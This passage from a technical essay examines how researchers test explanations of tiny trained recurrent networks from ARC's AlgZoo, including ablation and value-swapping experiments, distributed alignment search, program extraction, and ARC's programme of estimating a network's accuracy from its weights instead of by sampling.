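Removing neuron 4 therefore empties a second neuron and turns three others into copies of the made-up neuron without memory. The candle-mi probe would still label all three as leave-one-out maxima. The drop in accuracy measures the loss of everything that depends on neuron 4. Zeroing neuron 2 instead would also destroy the running maximum, because neuron 4 would then compare each number only with its own previous value. Both ablations should do serious damage, so the damage can't show which neuron holds the old maximum and which holds the latest increase.

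Zeroing can also put the network into a state that it never reaches on its own. Neuron 4 is at zero in most steps, but neuron 2 is at zero only until the step after the first positive number. If neuron 2 is set to zero late in the list, the network may fail because the combination of values is unfamiliar. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* instead swaps in values from other inputs, chosen so that the behaviour should stay the same if the hypothesis being tested is right. For example, neuron 2 should hold 0.5, the largest number before the newest, after both (0.5, -1, 1.2) and (-0.3, 0.5, 2), so copying its value from the second list into the first should make no difference. If accuracy falls, neuron 2 holds something besides that maximum and the network uses it.

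Another safeguard is a control ablation. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested three language models, some of which send their hidden state through the same layers several times. Removing the direction in the hidden state that represented a concept from the prompt left 61% to 72% of previously correct answers intact. Removing the direction for an unrelated word left all of them intact, so the damage was specific to the concept. This control is hard to apply to M(16,10), because almost any ablation there does great damage and almost no neuron is unrelated to the task.

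The same experiments show that an ablation that has no effect can also be misleading, because a neuron may be part of the mechanism even if removing it changes nothing. In one of the looped models, removing the concept during the second loop alone never changed the answer, because later loops restored the missing content.

Keane also set every number except the two largest to zero, which raised the network's accuracy from 95.3% to 100%. The errors on ordinary lists therefore depend on the other eight numbers. The textbook algorithm discards those numbers, but M(16,10) must retain some information about them that sometimes changes the answer. An account that describes only the two largest numbers can't predict the network's errors, though it may explain its correct answers.

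### Predicting the direction of the damage

An ablation is more informative if the account predicts what the network will do, not just that it will get worse. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) provide a good example in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. They trained networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which are random processes that switch between a few hidden states and whose output probabilities depend on the current state. The networks use the same update as AlgZoo's, with ReLU and no biases, but they have 50 to 200 neurons and, in most versions, several inputs per step.

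In a network imitating a two-state process, two groups of three "kick neurons" seemed to start the switches between states, one group for each direction. If so, silencing the kick neurons should trap the network in its current state, and doubling their values should push it too far. Both predictions held. Cutting off the random input that drives these neurons had the same effect as silencing them, while interfering with neurons outside the populations driving the switches left the switching intact.

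The running-maximum account can be tested in the same way. Doubling neuron 4 when a new maximum arrives should make the stored maximum too high by the size of the latest increase. In the list (0.5, -1, 1.2, 0.9), the stored value after 1.2 would be 0.5 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.9, so a later 1.5 would not count as a new maximum. Silencing neuron 4 at that step should leave the stored maximum at 0.5, so 0.9 would count as a new maximum.

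### Intervening at one step at a time

Measuring accuracy with a neuron silenced for the whole list does not show at which steps the network needs that neuron. With exact weights, neuron 4 is positive at only about 22% of the steps in a Gaussian list, so silencing it at a single random step should usually change nothing. It should matter only at steps where a new positive maximum arrives.

In 2025, *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* used ablations over short windows of time to identify the neurons that matter during each window. It also used the Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each neuron would change every neuron at the next step, to show how the connections between those neurons change from step to step.

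For a network like M(16,10), the Jacobian at each step is the masked W_hh that Keane used to build his operators. In networks with activation functions smoother than ReLU, the Jacobian is only a local approximation.

The method recovered the right circuits in a ring attractor, a network that stores a position as a bump of activity on a circle. In a second synthetic task, inferring the state of a hidden Markov process, the circuits it found decoded that state as well as the full network did. In a network trained to store and switch memories, it identified a memory circuit that stayed stable during a change of context and a separate gating circuit that reorganised. An analysis that averages over time would have missed this difference.

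In 2026, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* reported high precision on synthetic tasks with known mechanisms, and more robust results than methods that choose neurons by correlation. It then applied its method to anatomically constrained networks trained on recordings of visual behaviour from the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation. The synthetic tests matter most for networks trained on ranking tasks, because they were the only tests where the researchers could compare the recovered circuit with the correct one. AlgZoo's tasks have known correct answers, but only its handcrafted networks have known circuits. Those networks would be a natural test of whether the method can find a running-maximum circuit.

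### Overwriting the running maximum

Overwriting neurons 2 and 4 with their values from another list tests what they represent more directly than silencing them does. If their sum is the running maximum, the network should continue as though the new sum were the largest number so far. The weights into neurons 1, 6 and 7 then determine how each should respond.

Take the list (0.5, -1, 1.2, 0.9) and intervene after 1.2 arrives, when neurons 2 and 4 hold 0.5 and 0.7 and the three comparators hold zero. Once the network reads 0.9, the five neurons should hold these values:

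| Change before 0.9 arrives | Neurons 2 and 4 become | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.7) | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Silence neuron 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double neuron 4 | (0.5, 1.4) | 1.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Copy both from (1.2, 0.1, 0.3) | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Copy both from (0.3, 2, 0.4) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

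The fourth row is the most informative. Its source list has the same maximum as the original, 1.2, but the maximum arrived earlier, so neuron 2 holds all of it and neuron 4 holds nothing. Although the values of both neurons change a great deal, the account predicts that neurons 1, 2, 4 and 7 will respond exactly as before. Only neuron 6 should respond differently, because it takes input from neuron 2 but not from neuron 4. If neuron 2 alone represented the maximum and neuron 4 only signalled a change, neurons 2 and 7 should also respond differently.

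The table doesn't predict the network's final answer, because the other 11 neurons still hold some information about the original list. In the last row, they may encode a recent 1.2 at position 2 while neurons 2 and 4 encode an older 2. No real list produces that combination, and the output layer may respond to it in a way the account doesn't cover. Looking at the five neurons one step later largely avoids this, because the weights to them from the other 11 are close to zero.

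ARC's post and the readers' comments don't report this experiment. For exact weights, the algebra guarantees the result, so running the experiment would mainly measure how much the small deviations matter. For instance, if neuron 7 came out at 0.28 instead of 0.3, the 0.02 difference would be the combined effect of everything the account treats as zero or one. Repeating the swap on thousands of lists would show how large such errors usually are and whether they grow with the swapped maximum.

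### When no single neuron holds the variable

The sum of neurons 2 and 4 corresponds to a direction in the hidden state rather than a single neuron. ARC found this direction by reading the weights, but in a densely connected network such a direction may involve every neuron.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) automatically looks for directions in the hidden state that represent a given variable. The researcher first writes a program with named variables and proposes that the network represents one of them. DAS rotates the hidden state into new coordinates, z = Qh, and assigns some of them to the variable. It copies the values of those coordinates from one input's hidden state into another's, rotates the result back, and continues running the network. Training adjusts Q to make the network's outputs match what the program would produce after the same change to its variable. The score is the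 share of held-out cases in which the outputs match.

Rotating the activations of neurons 2 and 4 by 45° gives one coordinate proportional to their sum and another to their difference. Swapping only the sum coordinate would change the maximum but not the difference. It could also create impossible states. If the neurons hold (1.2, 0) and the new sum is 0.5, keeping the difference gives (0.85, -0.35), but a ReLU neuron's activation can't be negative.

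Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) applied DAS to counting in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their networks saw between 1 and 20 items followed by a trigger and had to produce the same number of responses before stopping. One candidate program, Up-Down, keeps a variable for the current phase and a single count that rises during the item phase and falls during the response phase. Another, Up-Up, counts items and responses separately and stops when the counts are equal.

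They tested gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks with built-in switches that control how much of the old memory to keep. In the Multi-Object task, the items and the responses were different symbols, while in the Same-Object task they were identical. Besides rotations, the researchers tried more flexible linear maps, which can stretch the hidden state and need not keep the variables at right angles. The scores were:

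| Program and variable | Multi-Object, rotation | Same-Object, rotation | Multi-Object, linear map | Same-Object, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down, count | 0.946 | 0.370 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Up-Down, phase | 0.937 | 0.373 | 0.988 | 0.992 |
| Up-Up, item count | 0.481 | 0.250 | 0.917 | 0.974 |
| Up-Up, response count | 0.417 | 0.402 | 0.922 | 0.981 |

For the Multi-Object task, the rotation results clearly support Up-Down. For the Same-Object task, neither program fits, although the networks were also more than 99% accurate on it. A plot of the hidden states suggested a third method, in which the network adjusts the size of its steps so that it always stops after covering a fixed distance. A program based on this method scored only 58.1% with a rotation. Changing the symbols changed what the GRUs learned, or at least how they stored it. LSTMs, another type of gated recurrent network,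 still scored 0.958 for the Up-Down count on the Same-Object task.

Linear maps raised the scores for both programs, which makes a high score harder to interpret. The single count in Up-Down is the difference between the two counts in Up-Up, so a flexible enough map can turn one description into the other. The maps didn't fit every program well, since the one with adjustable steps reached only 72.2% and 89.4% on the two tasks. But a score of 0.97 for a variable means little until the tester has tried a rival program with the same method.

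Grant and colleagues also warn against relying on correlation. In an LSTM with 20 neurons, two neurons followed the count closely. If they stored the count, copying their values from one sequence into another should have transferred it, but the network behaved as predicted in only 39.9% of cases, with no consistent pattern in its errors. A probe like candle-mi's could easily have labelled both neurons as counters.

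Even successful swaps worked less well for larger counts and for larger differences between the old and new counts. The researchers call these variables graded because the networks don't store numbers as exactly as a program does. Wider GRUs also tended to align better with Up-Down. The researchers suggest that more dimensions make two variables more likely to lie at right angles. M(16,10) has only 16 dimensions to store at least two values and two positions, so a rotation might fail to separate its variables even if the textbook algorithm were a fair description of the network.

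### Replacing the network with a program

Writing an account as a program that runs in place of the network tests the whole account, because the program must specify every step. MIPS, a method by Michaud and colleagues, automates the writing of such programs by turning recurrent networks into Python code. It first searches for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly and simplifies its weights. It then writes the hidden states as bits or integers in a lookup table and looks for formulas that reproduce the table.

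The benchmark included two order statistics, the maximum and the minimum of the integers seen so far. MIPS solved neither, although GPT-4 Turbo solved both from examples. MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, mostly ones such as adding binary numbers, summing the last few numbers or recalling an earlier one. It also recovered programs for the absolute value of a number and the absolute difference between the last two, so it could handle some simple comparisons.

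Michaud and colleagues name two main causes of MIPS's failures. Sometimes noise and nonlinearity put a few wrong integers into the lookup table, which is enough to prevent an exact formula. In other cases, the network computes with continuous variables, so it isn't the finite-state machine that MIPS assumes. They attribute the failures on majority tasks to the second cause, which would also apply to AlgZoo's ranking networks.

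A correct program can still be a poor explanation. For the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS without its simplification steps produced a correct program with five variables that start at 198, -11, -3, 483 and 0 and mix with one another at every step. With those steps, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them up. Both programs always give the right answer, but only the second makes the method obvious. For binary addition, the researchers also used a verification tool to prove that the extracted program works for numbers of any length.

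One of the simplification steps rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. A tester could similarly replace part of M(16,10) by setting the 85 incoming weights of neurons 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 to exactly 0, 1 or -1, leaving the other 347 unchanged, and then measure the accuracy. If it stayed at 95.3%, the approximations in ARC's account would hardly matter. If it dropped, the other neurons might have adapted to the small deviations from those values, or the deviations might carry useful information.

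Extraction has advanced less than intervention since then. Michaud and colleagues proposed adding floating-point variables, which a running maximum of real numbers would need. The AlgZoo tools in *candle-mi 0.1.14* don't include program extraction. Grant and colleagues start with a human-written program and test whether the network's variables match it, because a program can reproduce a network's behaviour without using the same method. For example, sorting a list and keeping two running slots give identical answers to the second-argmax task.

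A replacement also has to make the same mistakes as the network, and equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that. M(16,10) is 95.3% accurate, but a program with the same accuracy could agree with it on as few as 90.6% of lists if the two never failed on the same list.

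## Predicting a network's accuracy from its weights

Swapping values and writing replacement programs both test an explanation of a trained network by running the network. ARC proposes testing whether the explanation lets someone deduce the network's performance from its weights, without running it. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Strictly, it should estimate the loss, which is what training minimised, but ARC uses accuracy because the two are closely related.

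The usual alternative is sampling. Someone who runs M(16,10) on 1,000 random lists and counts 953 right answers will estimate its accuracy at 95.3%, assuming that the untested lists are like the tested ones. A mechanistic estimate may not rely on this assumption for the network or any part of it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's account of the organisation's plans, applies this rule to pairs of neurons. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, someone making a mechanistic estimate may not assume from this that they are correlated in general.

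ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose a function has about a million possible inputs, and nothing known about its structure suggests an average output other than 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate is about 0.0001, because it includes the 100 known outputs and leaves the rest at 0. ARC believes that if the function does output 1 on every input, there is a short explanation for this. The mechanistic estimate should rise to 1 only once it can incorporate that explanation.

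Mechanistic estimates range from very poor to very good. Before any analysis, the natural estimate of M(16,10)'s accuracy is 10%, because the network chooses among ten positions, but this is off by 85 percentage points. For M(2,2), the error rate of 1 in 12,868 deduced from the angle between two lines is a very good estimate. ARC has two ways of scoring estimates between these extremes.

### Counting surprise in bits

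Surprise accounting measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves in place. A check that would succeed by chance half the time adds 1 bit, and one that would succeed by chance only once in 2,048 tries adds 11 bits, because 2^11 is 2,048. The total is the bits from all the checks in the explanation plus whatever surprise remains about the network's accuracy afterwards. Quoting the measured accuracy doesn't lower the total, because a calculation with a surprising result adds bits too.

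For M(2,2), ARC's count is:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons (this works for any weights) | 0 |
| Check the signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Check whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Deduce the formula for the difference between the logits | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions away from the diagonal | 4 |
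| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2,048 in both regions on the diagonal | 22 |
| Surprise left in the accuracy itself | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

The count could be slightly lower. By the formulas worked out earlier, the larger coefficient in the four regions away from the diagonal depends only on whether p, q, r or s is above or below 1. The explanation already includes that check, so the second group of 4 bits seems unnecessary.

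ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. If training did as well as picking the best of 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) random networks, it used 40 bits. ARC counts an explanation as a full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits training used. An explanation with a higher total treats some of what training produced as luck.

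ARC finds a match at 40 bits plausible for M(2,2), because training probably had to bring the coefficients on the diagonal close together. ARC doesn't measure the optimisation directly, so the claim of full understanding depends on this argument. The size of the weights gives only an upper limit of 320 bits, for ten 32-bit numbers.

### The price of an answer from sampling

The second score compares an estimate's squared error with the computation it takes, using sampling as the baseline. M(16,10) is right on a random list with probability 0.953, so the fraction it gets right over N random lists estimates its accuracy with an expected squared error of 0.953 × 0.047 / N, or about 0.045/N.

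One run takes 16 × 16 + 16 = 272 multiplications at each of the ten steps and another 160 for the logits, which makes 2,880. The prices are therefore:

| Lists sampled | Multiplications | Expected squared error | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,880 | 0.045 | 21 |
| 100 | 288,000 | 0.00045 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 28.8 million | 0.0000045 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.88 billion | 0.000000045 | 0.021 |

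Sampling has a squared error of about 129/C, where C is the number of multiplications it uses. To match sampling, a mechanistic method that is typically off by one percentage point can therefore use at most about 1.3 million multiplications, as many as 450 runs of the network. A method that is typically off by a tenth of a point can use 100 times as many.

For M(2,2), the mechanistic estimate takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of lists to be as accurate. M(4,3) is harder to analyze by deduction, and sampling it takes little compute because each run needs only 72 multiplications. ARC's two estimates for M(4,3) perform about as well as sampling.

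### The challenge for M(16,10)

ARC challenges other researchers to design a mechanistic method for estimating the accuracy of M(16,10) that matches the squared error of sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC says it would consider this a major research breakthrough. Fully understanding the network, as measured by surprise accounting, would be even harder.

A method's estimate for a single network could be close by chance. For example, a method that always answered 95.3% would be almost perfect for M(16,10) without any computation. ARC therefore suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions. If noise lowered the accuracy to 80%, the constant answer would be off by 15.3 points, and sampling only seven lists would do better. ARC used the same test for M(4,3).

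ARC considers it better to average over networks trained from different random starts, though this takes more compute. Noise can damage the structure that training built, whereas each retrained network has a working structure of its own. The five standard AlgZoo networks of the same shape can be used for this, and ARC says a good method should work well on them too.

None of the accounts of M(16,10) in the earlier sections meets the challenge, because each covers only part of the network or only special lists. In late May 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described good estimation methods for trained networks as hard to design, even for tiny ones.

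### Guaranteed accuracy for networks that find a maximum

A mathematical proof is a stricter way to predict accuracy from weights, because it guarantees a minimum accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues wrote such proofs for small transformers trained on max-of-k, the task of outputting the largest of k whole numbers.

The proof that takes the most computation checks every possible input and guarantees an accuracy of 99.92%. Another takes less computation by using the fact that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, and it guarantees 95.31%. One of the proofs that take the least computation guarantees only 28.41%. This low figure reflects the proof more than the network, because wherever a proof skips a detail, it has to allow for the worst case, and these allowances add up even if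 the worst cases never occur together.

Wu's heuristic estimator for max-of-k transformers gives a best guess instead of a guarantee, so it doesn't have to add up worst cases, and errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. ARC's mechanistic estimates have the same advantage. They also suit AlgZoo's ranking networks better than the most compute-intensive of the proofs, which requires checking every input, because nobody can check every possible list of real numbers.

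### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always keep up with sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC states it for an estimator that receives a network's weights together with an explanation, which may be no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights. For every network there should be an explanation with which the estimator satisfies these two limits, whatever the number of samples N:

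```
computation    ≤  constant × N × (computation for one run)
squared error  ≤  (variance of one run's result) / N
```

For the accuracy of M(16,10), the second limit is the 0.045/N given above. The estimator must also be mechanistic, since otherwise it could get its estimate by sampling.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could just state that the accuracy is 95.3%. ARC closes it by requiring good answers, on average, to a large set of related questions. For M(16,10), the questions could be about its accuracy on lists that begin with a particular number, such as 1.2 or -0.4. A short explanation has no room for a separate answer to each, so it has to describe something they have in common.

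ARC's argument for the principle is that a large deviation from a naive guess must have a cause. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and a naive analysis predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The cause might be that several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs and therefore vary together, which an explanation can describe. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, the explanation can specify the ten bits, and the estimator can try all the combinations.

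The second possibility also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling. If the budget allows 512 runs, the estimator can try half of the combinations and must guess 0.5 for the rest, so its error is only somewhat smaller than the error from sampling. ARC expects larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in December 2026 on a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a small margin, large enough that its squared errors at successive budgets add up to a finite total. Sampling's squared errors have no finite total because they fall in proportion to 1/budget, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit.

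The researchers found such estimators for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a central part of the general conjecture. The researchers verified the counterexample with Lean, a proof-checking program, and now consider the general conjecture very likely false. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator match sampling, but it makes Hilton and colleagues slightly less confident in that principle.

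### Following a distribution through the network

The running-maximum circuit in neurons 2 and 4 can illustrate how an estimate works without samples. Suppose the aim is to find the average maximum that the circuit stores after reading ten Gaussian numbers. After each step, the stored maximum S has some distribution. The exact shape is awkward, so the estimate replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. Standard formulas then give the mean and variance of max(S, x) for the next number x, and the process repeats. With exact weights, this gives:

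| Numbers read | Estimated average of S | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.689 | 0.681 |
| 5 | 1.160 | 1.170 |
| 10 | 1.517 | 1.539 |

The final estimate is 1.4% too low. Sampling would need about 700 lists to reach the same squared error, which takes far more computation than these ten rounds of simple arithmetic. But sampling gets more accurate with more lists, whereas repeating the calculation can't improve the answer. A better estimate would require tracking more than the mean and variance.

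Cumulants are a series of quantities that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first two are the mean and the variance, and the third measures lopsidedness. Joint cumulants describe how several neurons vary together. Cumulant propagation computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, and with more computation it can include higher-order ones.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) uses this method to estimate the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a kind of feedforward network, when the weights are random and the inputs are Gaussian. Width matters because each neuron in a wide layer adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, so the sum is close to Gaussian.

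ARC proves that, for a fixed number of layers, its best algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach the same error, and that the ratio between the two grows in proportion to the width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its best algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Some needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but they often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code for the hardware.

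The advantage was even larger for rare outputs. An event of probability 1/(100N) will usually not occur in N samples, but ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30%, using roughly as much arithmetic as drawing those samples.

### Why depth favours sampling

Each layer adds its own approximation error, which carries into the next layer. Sampling avoids this because every run computes every layer exactly. With more layers, each run takes more compute, but no bias is introduced.

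ARC's proof therefore holds for a fixed depth and a large enough width. Matching the performance of sampling remains an open problem for random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026 to find better methods. AIcrowd gives contestants random networks and a fixed limit on arithmetic operations, and ranks their estimates of each final neuron's average value by squared error. Contestants may use sampling, but ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

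Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. There, by contrast, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial survey that a contestant wrote with help from a language model, describes several strong entries that replaced random inputs with a fixed set of up to 66,048 evenly spread directions. In one team's comparison, ordinary random sampling had 2.36 times the squared error of such a set.

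The same team also improved cumulant propagation. At layer 32, its version had 77% less error than a method that tracked cumulants up to the third order, but still had 7.94 times the error of the evenly spread directions.

This comparison is a little unfair to the cumulant method, which used only about 0.2% of the permitted arithmetic. But a method that tracked fourth-order cumulants more fully took roughly 200 times as much arithmetic and had about twice the error. Phase 1 therefore shows that, at this depth, contestants found it easier to gain accuracy from a large budget by improving sampling than by refining the deduction, though it doesn't show that sampling is better at every budget.

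For Phase 2, the organisers chose 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. AIcrowd set the closing date for 17 October 2026, and winners are due in mid-November. The score alone decides most of the prize money, but one prize is for the best algorithmic idea. For this prize, ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

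### Why a trained network with 16 neurons is harder

M(16,10) is far smaller than any network in the contest, but it lacks almost all the properties that make the wide random networks tractable. The networks in ARC's successful tests were 64 times as wide as they were deep, and those in Phase 1 were eight times as wide. M(16,10), unrolled over its ten steps, is only 1.6 times as wide as it is deep.

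Its neurons are also far from Gaussian. Neuron 2 adds up just two values, too few for many small contributions to average out, and Neuron 4 is exactly zero at most steps. The Gaussian replacement worked fairly well for the average of the running maximum, but accuracy depends on which of ten logits is highest, and that can depend on a small gap between two numbers. Estimating how often the network fails requires the joint behaviour of the hidden state and the ranking of the list, and small errors in either can throw the estimate off by as much as the 4.7% failure rate itself.

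Recurrence adds another difficulty. In a random feedforward network, each layer's weights are independent of those in earlier layers. M(16,10) applies the same matrix, W_hh, at every step, so a pattern that the matrix amplifies can build up as the network processes the list. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs for this reason. It thinks solving them might be major progress towards the principle in full generality, because recurrent networks can in theory carry out any computation.

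Training then adds structure that serves the task. Neuron 1, for example, relies on parts of neurons 6 and 7 cancelling, so an estimate that treated those two as independent would get neuron 1 wrong. In a random network, ARC can start with the simplest cumulants and add others in order of complexity. ARC points out that in a trained network, particular high-order relations can become much more important, and the algorithm needs a way to identify them.

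ARC proposes giving the estimator advice, meaning extra information about what to track. An algorithm would update the advice after each training step, starting from the randomly initialized network. For M(16,10), ARC expects that a solution would have to combine formulas like those for neurons 2 and 4 with the symmetry arguments that worked for M(4,3), and that an algorithm would have to carry out most of this analysis.

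### The dispute over full understanding

An estimate of 95.3% would not, by itself, tell anyone how M(16,10) finds the second largest number, so many people would find it a strange kind of explanation. ARC accepts much of this. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC says that the explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, because an algorithm would read it. In the AlgZoo post, ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

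Estimating a network's accuracy from an account of how it works is a way to tell how much the account leaves out. The formulas for neurons 2 and 4 are easy to understand, but they aren't enough to work out how often the network fails. A verbal description of the other neurons could sound just as convincing and still leave out something essential. If the description led to accurate estimates for many noisy versions of the network, that would be unlikely to be luck.

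ARC also wants the estimate itself, because its long-term aim is to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, which may be too rare for any test to catch. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows what the conditions are and that they are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results to get 10^-18. Direct sampling would take about 10^18 runs.

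An accurate estimate therefore seems better as a test of an explanation than as a definition of one. For M(2,2) the distinction doesn't matter, because the short argument that gives the network's accuracy also explains how the network works. For M(16,10), someone might estimate the accuracy successfully and still not know what neuron 8 does.

The test also depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Without the requirement that an estimate be mechanistic, sampling would pass. Hilton and colleagues had hoped to replace the word with the formal property of beating sampling, which would have let AI systems search for estimators automatically. The counterexample ruled out the strongest version of this idea. Another problem is that sampling at evenly spread points often beats random sampling in the same way without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues still find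 the property useful as a rough guide, but they no longer prioritize this line of research.

Another objection is that completely explaining tiny networks is a poor use of researchers' time. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress by experiment. By that standard, curiosity alone does not justify spending a year on 432 weights.

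ARC released AlgZoo partly in response to this debate. ARC argues that large language models can easily perform AlgZoo's tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model fully must first be able to understand networks like these. This argument is sound for people who hope for full understanding, but it gives others no reason to seek it. The pragmatic team can accept the argument and still conclude that full understanding is too far away to be worth pursuing.

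Tiny networks may also be unrepresentative of large ones. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that large language models are much tidier than most researchers had believed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his preliminary estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. If large networks have enough neurons for each to have one main job, M(16,10), with only 16 neurons for the whole task, could be harder to interpret than its size suggests.

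Mowshowitz calls the work important but rejects the conclusion that interpretability will soon be solved. The case of M(16,10) supports the same caution. Approximate formulas for five of its neurons go beyond identifying each neuron's main function, but they have not been enough to predict the network's accuracy.

David Matolcsi, who contributed to ARC's work on AlgZoo, raised doubts about ARC's programme in his 2025 critique, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Part of the critique concerns the problem of finding explanations. The matching sampling principle is only the claim that a suitable explanation exists, and an explanation that nobody can find has no practical use.

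ARC's answer is a second version of the principle, in which an algorithm builds the explanation during training, using at most a fixed multiple of the computation that training uses. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds a reason from cryptography for watching training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code except its output for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless, but a record of how training built them could still reveal the structure.

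This answer is still a plan. According to the same article, ARC has no complete way to describe the structure that training creates, or to use a description once it has one, because it does not fully understand even one non-trivial example. The article says that continued failure to find good examples in simple models would be a serious warning sign.

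## What the mechanisms imply for unfamiliar inputs

M(16,10) is 95.3% accurate on lists of ten independent Gaussian numbers, the kind it was trained on. It also accepts lists of very large numbers, negative numbers or more than ten items, and its accuracy on those could be quite different. Some predictions about these lists follow from the network's three equations, whatever the weights are. Others rely on ARC's approximate formulas for five neurons, so they are conjectures about the network as a whole. Few measurements exist, and the main one is Keane's test on lists with only two non-zero numbers.

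### Multiplying every number by a constant

Multiplying every number in a list by the same positive constant c never changes the network's answer. To prove this, let h_t be the hidden state on the original list and g_t the hidden state on the multiplied list. Both start at zero, so g_0 = c·h_0. If g_t = c·h_t at some step, then

```
g_(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh c·h_t + W_hi c·x_t)
        = c · ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)
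        = c · h_(t+1)
```

The second line holds because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. By induction, the final hidden state is c times the original one, and so are the logits. The same position therefore still has the highest logit. With biases, the sum inside the ReLU would include a term that c doesn't multiply, and the proof would fail.

Accuracy therefore depends only on the ratios between the numbers in a list. Apart from the effects of rounding and overflow, it is the same for Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 1,000 as for those with a standard deviation of 1.

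Scaling up the inputs doesn't change which mistakes the network makes, but it increases the loss on them because the network gives its wrong answers higher probabilities. For example, if the logits are 2, 0 and 0 and the second position is correct, the loss is about 2.24. Multiplying the inputs by ten makes the logits 20, 0 and 0 and the loss about 20.

### Adding a constant to every number

Adding a constant c to every number also leaves the correct answer unchanged, but the equations predict that the network will fail if c is large enough. Dividing the shifted list by c doesn't affect the network's answer, and it turns each number into 1 + x_t/c. As c grows, these numbers all approach 1, so the logits approach those for a list of ten 1s. If one position has the highest logit on that list, the network will output that position for every list once c is large enough, and its accuracy on random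 lists will fall to 10%.

The argument fails only if the highest logits for the list of 1s are exactly tied. The handcrafted network for two numbers has such a tie, because its logits depend only on the difference between the numbers. Training is very unlikely to produce an exact tie.

For M(2,2), we can work out how quickly accuracy falls. Near the diagonal, its two coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so it gets a pair wrong if the numbers are in the unfavourable order and differ by less than that fraction. Adding 1,000 to both numbers turns (0.1, 0.4) into (1000.1, 1000.4). The difference is still 0.3, but the network now needs a difference of about 0.49. With independent Gaussian numbers, the predicted error rates are:

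| Added to both numbers | Difference needed | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.14% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 13.5% |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 50% |

Without a shift, the error rate is 0.008%. M(2,2) therefore tolerates moderate shifts well, but at 10,000 it is no better than guessing.

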